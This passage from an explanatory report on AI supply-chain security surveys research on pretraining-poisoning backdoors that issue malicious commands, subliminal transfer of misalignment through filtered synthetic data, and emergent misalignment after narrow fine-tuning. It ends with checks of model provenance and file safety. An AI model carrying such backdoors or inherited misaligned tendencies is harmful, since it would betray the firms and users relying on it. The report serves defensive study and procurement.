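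This account approximates a single small step. Over 3,000 steps both gradients change, so their starting values can't predict what will happen to the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues don't extend the account to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. If the trigger never comes up, the payload doesn't either, so training never penalizes it.

The backdoor may also have survived reinforcement learning because that stage probably changed the weights far less than fine-tuning did. It used a step size at least 100 times smaller, and 150 updates instead of 3,000. It's unclear whether much heavier reinforcement learning would preserve a backdoor equally well. Cursor's own training on top of the Kimi base, for example, used about three-quarters of Composer 2's total compute, a far larger share than in either of the October studies.

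### Why fine-tuning reveals one backdoor and erodes another

The two October studies seem to disagree about how supervised fine-tuning affects backdoors. In the largest models that Hu and colleagues trained, fine-tuning raised the ordinary-string trigger's success rate within 32 attempts from 30.2% to 92.0%, and the rare-string trigger's from 0.4% to 13.1%. In the models that Zhan and colleagues tested, fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor.

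The difference lies mainly in what the models could do before fine-tuning. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet learned to answer a request with a command, so testing it for a malicious command partly tests whether it can produce commands on request. Fine-tuning teaches it that skill, and the association it learned from the poisoned data can then affect its behavior. Zhan and colleagues began with models that could already follow instructions and had learned the backdoor last. The backdoor worked every time before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could only lower its success rate.

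Fine-tuning may have eroded the backdoor in the first study too, with the new skill more than offsetting the loss. Hu and colleagues could observe only the net effect. A developer can therefore infer little about an agent from a clean result on its base model, even leaving aside backdoors designed to switch on after a later change.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on its payload. In the study by Hu and colleagues, direct preference optimization hardly affected the malicious command, and the ordinary-string rate went from 92.0% to 91.3%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the same method, run on clean data, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. That backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the clean data consisted of preferences for harmless answers, so the training worked directly against the payload. Hu and colleagues also used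 preference data about harmlessness, but their payload was a download command in the middle of a routine setup task, which has little to do with harmlessness.

Earlier results fit this pattern. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived both fine-tuning and preference training, and in some models it still worked on every triggered prompt. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that two other backdoors from that study, which made models spread false beliefs and leak prompts, also survived. Only the backdoor that made models answer harmful requests held up poorly, and safety training is most directly aimed at preventing that behavior.

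If the pattern holds, a firm's training is most likely to remove misbehaviour it already trains against and least likely to remove misbehaviour the firm hasn't thought of. Even the misbehaviour it trains against may survive, since the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training directed at unsafe behaviour.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hu and colleagues' main experiments assumed that an attacker could slip half a million documents into a training corpus. That is a lot, although the web is large and nobody reads most of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used far fewer in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it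 saw a short trigger string.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. For the largest models, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. Developers had tended to assume that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the corpus, which would get harder as corpora grow. Souly and colleagues' result means that an attacker might need no more documents for a large model than for a small one.

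The 250-document result doesn't show that so few documents can compromise a finished product. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor in models that had only been pretrained, and they state that they didn't assess whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training. Some of their side experiments suggest that many would not. Continued pretraining on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers almost eliminated a similar one. The fine-tuning was an easy case for the defender because the examples directly countered the switch to German.

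Hu and colleagues tested small doses of poison through the whole pipeline, with one training run for each. At 250 documents, the malicious command never appeared in the finished agent, in any of five combinations of model size and trigger. At 2,500 documents, the rare string produced the command within 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests in the largest model. That dose is 0.0005% of the corpus, or 500,000 tokens, about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. That much poison reliably makes a base model produce gibberish, but it rarely worked when the backdoor had to survive post-training and issue a command.

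The trace seems real, since the same requests without the trigger produced no malicious commands. Its size is much less certain, because a dose 20 times larger gave a lower rate, 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance differences between single runs. The 1.4% rate corresponds to 0.07% per attempt. If that held across different requests, an attacker who reached 1,000 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

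### What small models leave open

The largest model that Hu and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. They expect the problem to be at least as severe in leading models, because success rose with size in their experiments and showed no sign of levelling off. But they tested only three sizes over a sevenfold range, which is weak support for such a long extrapolation, and the other studies' results are mixed. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived better in larger models. The conventional backdoors that Cui and colleagues planted survived best in their smallest model. Zhan and colleagues found no consistent trend, but their largest model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so their comparison isn't a clean test of size.

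Nobody has established whether a malicious command that has to survive post-training requires poisoning a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of tokens. The experiments at low doses were too few to settle it. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 10 billion tokens, 100 times as many as Hu and colleagues used, which would be a serious obstacle for most attackers. If the absolute number matters, as it did for gibberish, 100 million tokens might still be enough.

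Large developers also train models differently from how these studies did. Many now add a phase of training on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues point out that its effect on poisoning is unknown. Post-training at a major developer is longer and more varied than in any of these studies, which might weaken a backdoor further or, as with the small models, teach the model new skills that the backdoor can use.

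The accounting firm's own training was far more limited. Its contractor trained only an adapter, on a narrow set of examples. Because the base weights stay frozen, the adapter could suppress an inherited backdoor but not delete it, and the suppression would end if the firm removed the adapter. Such small, specialised training gives the firm even less reason for confidence than the fine-tuning that left 7% to 20% of the backdoor in place.

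In both new studies, the malicious act was a fixed command, which is the easiest kind of payload for a researcher to count and for a harness to block. The firm's rule against planted weaknesses concerns a harder case, in which a model writes a subtle flaw suited to the code it is working on. Hu and colleagues call this case particularly worrying, but they did not test it. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor for writing vulnerable code can survive safety training, but the researchers had trained that backdoor into the model directly. It is unknown whether poisoned web text could plant one that lasts.

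## Judging whether misalignment passes from one model to the next

A downstream firm can also end up with a misaligned model without anyone having planted the fault. The firm might start from a misaligned base model, train on the outputs of another misaligned model, or cause the misalignment through its own fine-tuning. Researchers have produced misalignment in all three ways in experiments, though mostly in small models.

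Inherited misalignment needs no trigger, so ordinary tests have some chance of revealing it. But someone has to think to test for it, and the model's training data may contain no visible sign of it.

### Tendencies that begin in pretraining

The web text used for pretraining includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction about hostile machines to research papers about deceptive ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and one from web text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One of them was given documents that showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other was given documents that showed them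 behaving well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering two actions. In one question, the model has found a way to change its own training data so that it responds less to its operators, and must decide whether to do so. On the main group of questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the rate to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

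The synthetic documents described situations from those same questions, so familiarity may explain part of the change. On a second group of questions with no matching documents, the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence, but the fall to 9% is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

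All four models then went through the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimization. When the system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had seen good examples. Tice and colleagues next trained the finished models on nearly 1.9 million more harmless conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates stayed roughly the same. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on ordinary coding work therefore shouldn't expect the fine-tuning to correct the model's tendencies in other areas.

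The evidence that tendencies last through post-training is weaker for bad ones than for good ones. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to remove in post-training once a model has learned to represent it clearly. But the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training in some models that received the bad examples only late in training. The post-training was also fairly simple. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse by people, whereas the questions were about deception and power-seeking. A developer who trained against those directly might remove more of the misalignment.

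### A preference hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, after filtering out anything undesirable. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that has nothing to do with them. They call this subliminal learning. An earlier account by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describes the main experiment:

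1. They gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and threw away any answer that didn't fit a strict numerical format.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. This was the student.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student chose owls much more often than the original model did. It also chose them more often than a control student that had trained on numbers from the model without the owl prompt, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the change. The same happened with other animals and with trees.

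The filter could have missed something. Cloud and colleagues read many of the sequences themselves and asked language models to classify them, and neither method reliably detected the trait. A model that read the examples in its prompt, without training on them, couldn't reliably identify it either.

Cloud and colleagues then replaced the owl teacher with a misaligned one. Students trained on its number sequences still became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version, a teacher that had been trained on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only solutions that were correct and whose reasoning looked aligned. The student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. A developer would want correct worked solutions in synthetic data, but checking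 their quality did not reveal this fault.

### Why shared starting weights matter

In these experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same base. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. Traits can therefore pass between two products with different names.

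Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher slightly. If the student takes one small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs, its weights can't move away from the teacher's and will normally move towards them, even if the inputs have nothing to do with what the teacher learned.

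A simplified case with one numerical output shows why. Let *d* be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's weights. Let *J* list how much the output rises when each weight increases by one unit. For small changes, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J · d. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by:

s = η (J · d) J

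The inner product of the student's change with the teacher's is then:

s · d = η (J · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If training changed the teacher in the direction that best reduced its loss on some task, then to a first approximation the student's loss on that task will also fall or stay the same.

For example, suppose the model has two weights, the teacher's change is (3, −1), and the output is equally sensitive to both weights, so J is (1, 1). The teacher's output is then 2 higher than the student's. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.2, 0.2). The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two changes is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4, which is positive, so the student has moved towards the teacher overall.

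The result depends on *J* being the same for both models. If a student with different starting weights had sensitivities of (−1, 1), the same difference of 2 would change its weights by (−0.2, 0.2). The inner product would be −0.8, and the student would move away.

The theorem covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many. It gives the direction of the change but not the size, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will become visible. It also shows only that shared starting weights are enough to produce the effect, which leaves open whether a trait can pass between models with different ones.

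### Transfer between different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that traits can pass between models that don't share starting weights. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, for which they could vary the starting weights, the training data and its order, and the model's size and architecture. The traits were mostly favourite animals. They measured how much more probability each student gave to the teacher's animal than a matched control did.

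| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
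| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians overstate how strong transfer between different models usually was, because they exclude every student that failed to beat all the controls. When the starting weights and data order both differed, 81% of students were excluded. Even so, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain, and one student in this condition gained 61.1 points. The difference between conditions was smaller in OLMo, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points in the other conditions.

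Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make a large difference when a student trains on numbers generated by a teacher. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. A commercial developer would probably notice this damage and avoid it. The detailed experiments also used models with only 160 million parameters, far smaller than any a firm would choose for a coding agent.

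Ordinary text may pass traits between models more easily than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Prose can contain hints that a filter misses, and models from different families can respond to the same hint.

### What carries the trait

Researchers disagree about how the transfer works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to the activations to push a model towards a behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated one by comparing a model's average activations with and without a prompt such as "You love cats."

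On this account, the prompt acts on the teacher much as the steering vector would. The vector makes the model favour cats when the subject is animals, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways that mean nothing to a reader. A student with the same internal structure can best imitate those changes by learning a similar vector, which makes it favour cats too. In a different model, the same concept affects numbers differently, so a student built on that model learns little.

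Several of their experiments support this. Training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's prompt had. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model reproduced the preference, and undoing it in the student removed more than half the behaviour. They also tried 16 animals. For four, including raccoons and frogs, the steering vector never produced a preference, and the students didn't learn one either.

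Other parts of the account are in dispute. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when they trained an adapter with an adaptive optimizer, a common type that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with a simpler optimizer. They also found that how well a vector could steer the model no longer predicted transfer once they controlled for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference.

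Findings also differ from earlier work on where in the data the signal lies. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect, but OLMo students kept only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers between answers removed most of the effect. The signal may take different forms in different models.

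The dispute affects which precautions make sense for a firm. If only adapters picked up hidden traits, a firm could avoid those traits by training all the weights instead. The Pythia result makes it unsafe to rely on that. The accounting firm's contractor trained an adapter, and researchers have found the effect most consistently in that setting.

### When the teacher only scores the answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for the words in them. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. This method may seem safer than ordinary distillation because the student never trains on text the teacher wrote.

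Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that it isn't. They made misaligned teachers by training models on harmful advice or harmful criticism about medicine or sport. The students started from the same aligned model as their teachers. When they trained on the teachers' own answers, another AI model first removed any that looked misaligned. These are the rates of misaligned answers for Llama, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters:

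| How the student learned | General requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| From the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| From the teacher's answers and full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| From its own answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers averaged 83.3%. The general requests were for things like advice and summaries, so subtly bad answers could have passed the filter. The maths results are harder to explain that way. In one version, the student trained on the dataset's own correct solutions, with the teacher supplying only probabilities, and its rate still reached 21.8%.

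Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines what kind of misalignment the student learns, while the training data affects how much. Filtering the student's own answers during on-policy training didn't reduce the misalignment. When the researchers gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, the students returned to nearly their original behaviour.

Using a teacher with a different base may offer less protection here than it does with number sequences. Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher with its own base. Part of the explanation is that a teacher that likes bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability almost everywhere, and the student has access to those probabilities. When Tang and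 colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished. Misalignment has no such short list of words to leave out. We don't yet know whether it passes as easily between different bases, because Askin and colleagues always used a teacher and student with the same base.

### Ten generations of training

A model trained on another model's output may produce training data for a third. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten such generations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on those sequences. That copy wrote the numbers used to train the next one, and so on. They ran three such chains.

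The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer when asked to choose an animal. The next generation mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original Qwen never mentioned them in 300 answers. Most of the decline came in the first step, and the rest was slow.

Vo and colleagues also used a probe to examine the models' activations. The owl training had shifted the teachers' activations away from the original model's in a particular direction, and the probe measured how far each model's activations had shifted in that direction. In the tenth generation, the shift was still more than half as large as in the teachers. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation models didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but the probe still detected the shift on every test question.

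In practice, this resembles an unintended backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary system prompt. A developer who tested one of these models without the default prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone, but later deploying the model with the prompt would have brought it back. The probe wouldn't have helped a downstream firm, because building it required the original teachers and knowledge of what they had learned.

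The percentages come from favourable conditions. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the number filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random settings, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain where very little output passed the filter, the trait disappeared. Every generation also started from the same base model, which is the easiest case for transfer. Real chains of models mix data from many sources, and nobody knows whether mixing would weaken a trait or reinforce it.

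### Misalignment created by fine-tuning

A firm can also end up with a misaligned model even if it starts with a well-behaved one and uses no teacher model. This can happen through emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model only to write insecure code, and it then produced text endorsing rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny.

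Askin and colleagues made each misaligned teacher by training a model on about 4,100 examples of a single kind, such as bad medical advice. The teachers then gave harmful answers on other subjects too. The misbehaviour generally spread more to requests for the same task than to requests on the same topic. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. One explanation in the research is that training can make a model harmful in general more easily than it can make it harmful in one subject alone.

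Good tendencies from pretraining didn't prevent later misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on examples of well-behaved AI. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, that model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

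The accounting firm's contractor could cause something similar by accident. The adapter learns from pairs of faulty and corrected code. If a script reversed the pairs, the adapter would learn to introduce faults into correct code, which is close to training it on insecure code. Including a few bad fixes among thousands of good ones would be a much milder mistake, and experiments in which every example is harmful don't show what effect this would have.

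Harmless training data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 121 public adapters for one Qwen model and 92 for one of Google's open-weight Gemma models. They gave 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to each adapted model and its base model. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

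In many categories, the adapted models were on average more willing to comply than their base models. For Qwen, some of the largest increases were in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. But both families became more careful about copyright, and in many categories the variation between adapters was larger than the average change. Yoshida and colleagues also report the scores of a simple baseline that always guessed the most common result. These scores imply that between 44% and 65% of the model-category combinations in their test groups had barely changed.

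These adapters aren't a representative sample of commercial fine-tunes. Researchers built some to study misalignment and others to make models safer, and 17 of the Qwen adapters are snapshots from one group's training runs. The test also measured willingness to help with harmful requests, which is only one part of alignment. That may be why the result differs from the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, where further harmless training hardly changed how models answered questions about deception and power. The average change is of little use to a firm, because its chosen adapter could be much better or worse than average. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, since organisations may reuse a public fine-tune without repeating the base model's alignment training.

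### What to ask about teachers and synthetic data

Much of the evidence on hidden transfer concerns models' favourite animals, which researchers study because such preferences are harmless and easy to count. A tendency to write slightly unsafe code would be harder to measure, and might pass between models more easily or less easily. The experiments with misaligned teachers are closer to what a firm should worry about, but they tested answers to questions rather than the work of a coding agent.

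They still give good reason to ask where training data came from. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* proposes that safety evaluations may need to cover the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. Suppose the accounting firm's contractor had too few real bug fixes and generated more with another copy of the same base model. The firm should ask:

- Which model wrote the data, and which base did it start from? A teacher with the same base as the student is the riskiest choice when the student trains on the teacher's text.
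- Did the student learn only from text, or also from the teacher's probabilities? A text filter can't remove a trait that the probabilities carry.
- What was the teacher trained on, and what system prompt did it have when it wrote the data? Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference.
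- Which system prompts did the testers use? They should include the one that the finished product will use and the one used in training.
- What did the filter throw away? Some of Vo and colleagues' teachers put owls into more than 70% of their supposed number sequences. Anyone who read the rejected data would have noticed at once.

A firm that can train on several datasets from the same teacher can also check for traits that all of them pass on. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, fine-tune one base model separately on each dataset and compare the resulting weight changes. Skills vary with the task, while a trait of the teacher should appear in every set of changes to about the same degree. Their method finds the most consistent change and exaggerates it so that a person can see its effect. It recovered animal preferences even though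 the researchers didn't specify which trait to look for. The method always finds a change, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, so someone still has to interpret the result.

The supplier's answers may also be wrong. Tang and colleagues planned to use a set of published research models that were supposed to have different starting weights. They found that the models didn't, and had to train replacements.

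## Checking which model you have

How well a firm can verify a model's identity depends on how it got access to the model. If the firm downloaded the model, it can check every byte of the file against what the supplier published. If a supplier claims to have built one model from another, the firm usually has to compare the two statistically. If the model runs on another company's servers, the firm can study the model's answers or ask for a statement signed by the hardware.

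### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of a model's weights produces an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file whose hash matches the supplier's is the supplier's file. But the firm needs the right hash to compare with. If the hash comes from the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can also replace the hash.

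A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to the supplier. The supplier signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This gives attackers a reason to steal the private key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids keeping such keys for long. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer or a training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that only allows additions.

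The log is a tree of hashes. Each pair of entries produces a joint hash, each pair of those produces another, and so on up to a single hash at the top. Proving that the log contains an entry takes about one hash per level, or 30 hashes for a billion entries. The log can't stop someone who has taken over a supplier's account from signing a bad model, but it keeps a public record of the signing. The supplier will notice only if it watches the log for its own name, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises.

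### Verifying a signed model

A model is usually a folder containing several weight files, some settings and a tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. If the supplier signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. The Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing models avoids this by listing every file's hash in one manifest and signing the manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature sits in a separate file, so it works with any model format. With a Sigstore signature, the firm verifies a model as follows:

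1. It decides whose signature it will accept.
2. It checks that the certificate names that identity, that the signature fits the manifest, and that the log contains the signing event.
3. It computes the hash of every file on its own disk and compares it with the manifest.
4. It rejects the model if anything is missing or different.

The first step, deciding whose signature to expect, is easy to neglect. Anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the model came from the expected source. The other steps are mechanical and can detect missing files. When Red Hat signed an IBM model and then deleted one settings file, verification failed. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying a model after downloading it and again just before loading it, in case someone alters it in between.

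A valid signature shows that the holder of an identity signed these exact files. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a supplier can sign a backdoored model. It also doesn't cover anything that happened before signing. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible. Suppliers can also sign claims about a model, such as a benchmark score, but the signature only shows who made the claim.

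Signing helps only if suppliers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

### When the signature covers a different file

Even if the developer of the accounting firm's base model signed its 16-bit weights, that signature doesn't apply to the volunteers' 4-bit copy, which has different bytes. The volunteers could sign their copy, but this would show only who published it. To check that the copy was made from the original, somebody has to compress the signed weights in the same way and see whether the hashes match.

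Ordinary software can often be checked by rebuilding it and comparing the files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites tests in which more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical when rebuilt. Compressed models are harder to check this way because two honest people can compress the same model and get different files. The compression software searches for the best scale for each small block of weights. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation and round once, while others round twice. When two scales are nearly tied, this difference in rounding can change which one the software picks, and so change the stored weights.

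*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more than most. The information on the model cards was enough to reproduce only one file, and none of the four 4-bit ones. Setting the rounding correctly and copying the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model raised the total to seven. This still required the publisher's calibration file, which contains statistics from running the model on sample text. When the researchers recomputed one from the same text, 141 of the resulting model's 335 weight arrays changed.

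An exact match would be strong evidence that the volunteers had only compressed the model. It would not show whether the original weights were safe, and an attacker can design 16-bit weights that turn harmful when someone honestly compresses them. A near match is much weaker evidence. In the same study, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as harmless rounding differences, and the statistical check did not detect a targeted edit.

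### Model files that run programs

The firm should check a model's identity before loading it, because loading some models runs code. Pickle, a Python format for saving data, allows a file to contain instructions that run when a program opens it. The safetensors format is safer because its files have no place for a program. They contain only a header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each array of weights, and the weights themselves. This protects the computer that loads the file, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

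A model's repository may also include Python code, usually because the model has an unusual design that standard software can't run. If the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option, that code runs with all the user's privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Such code is far more common among popular models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the site's top 60 text-generation models required it. The paper also showed that malicious custom code can make a model memorise passwords from a firm's training data.

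Hugging Face scans uploads, but Siddiq and colleagues note that its scanners mainly check saved weight files, not the accompanying code. Attackers have also got past the scanners. The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that a model on the site opened a remote shell on the computer of anyone who loaded it. In 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two models with deliberately unusual pickle files that the site's scanner had not flagged. The files were broken, but the malicious code ran before loading failed.

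Downloading a model by name can also be unsafe. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 showed that when a Hugging Face user deletes their account, someone else can register its name and upload a different model at the old address. The researchers did this with abandoned names that still appeared in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, and gained access to the servers that ran the models. The firm should therefore request an exact version by its hash, which a new owner of the name can't reproduce with different files. It should also refuse pickle files, review any bundled code, and first load any new model on a machine with no stored passwords or network access.

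### Testing ancestry from the weights

A file hash often cannot establish where a model came from, because fine-tuning changes the weights. But the fine-tuned weights are usually still recognisably similar to the originals.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. The units in each layer of a network can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Fine-tuning preserves their order, so unit 5 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 5 of its parent, whereas unit 5 of an independently trained model resembles the other model's unit 5 no more than any of its other units.

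The test measures how similar the two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one and measures again. If the models are independent, the probability that the original order gives a higher similarity than all of 99 shuffled copies is 1 in 100. A faster version can produce much smaller probabilities. Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs of 21 models. One of the models had been fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens.

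A dishonest supplier can defeat this test by shuffling the units before publishing the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that first matches the units of the two models. It still told related models from unrelated ones after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that combines several such comparisons. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. It found the right parent for all 13 test models that had one among the candidates, and raised no false alarms in 107 other comparisons. These samples are small enough that, if the comparisons are independent, the results are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3% or a miss rate of about 20%.

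The tool can also compare a compressed copy with its original, which is what the accounting firm needs. A 4-bit copy of one Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The firm could use this comparison to catch a copy of the wrong model, but not to rule out a small malicious edit.

A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. Low scores can also mislead. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based similarity measures fell clearly for some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2.

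None of these methods detects distillation. A student that starts from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers. A finding of independence therefore doesn't rule out traits the student picked up from a misaligned teacher.

### Testing ancestry from the answers

If the weights aren't available, a tester can compare the models' answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the same short, random prompts to a model and the parent it is suspected to be derived from, and count how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test includes control models known not to be ancestors. The two models are judged to be related only if they agree significantly more often than the tested model agrees with any control.

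For example, suppose that a child agrees with its suspected parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. If the two models really agreed with the child equally often, the difference would have a standard error of about:

√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 3,000) ≈ 0.012

The observed difference of 0.10 is about eight standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. With rates of 33% and 32%, the difference would be less than one standard error and the test would not detect it. The full method also uses a stricter threshold when there are more controls, because each extra comparison could produce a false alarm.

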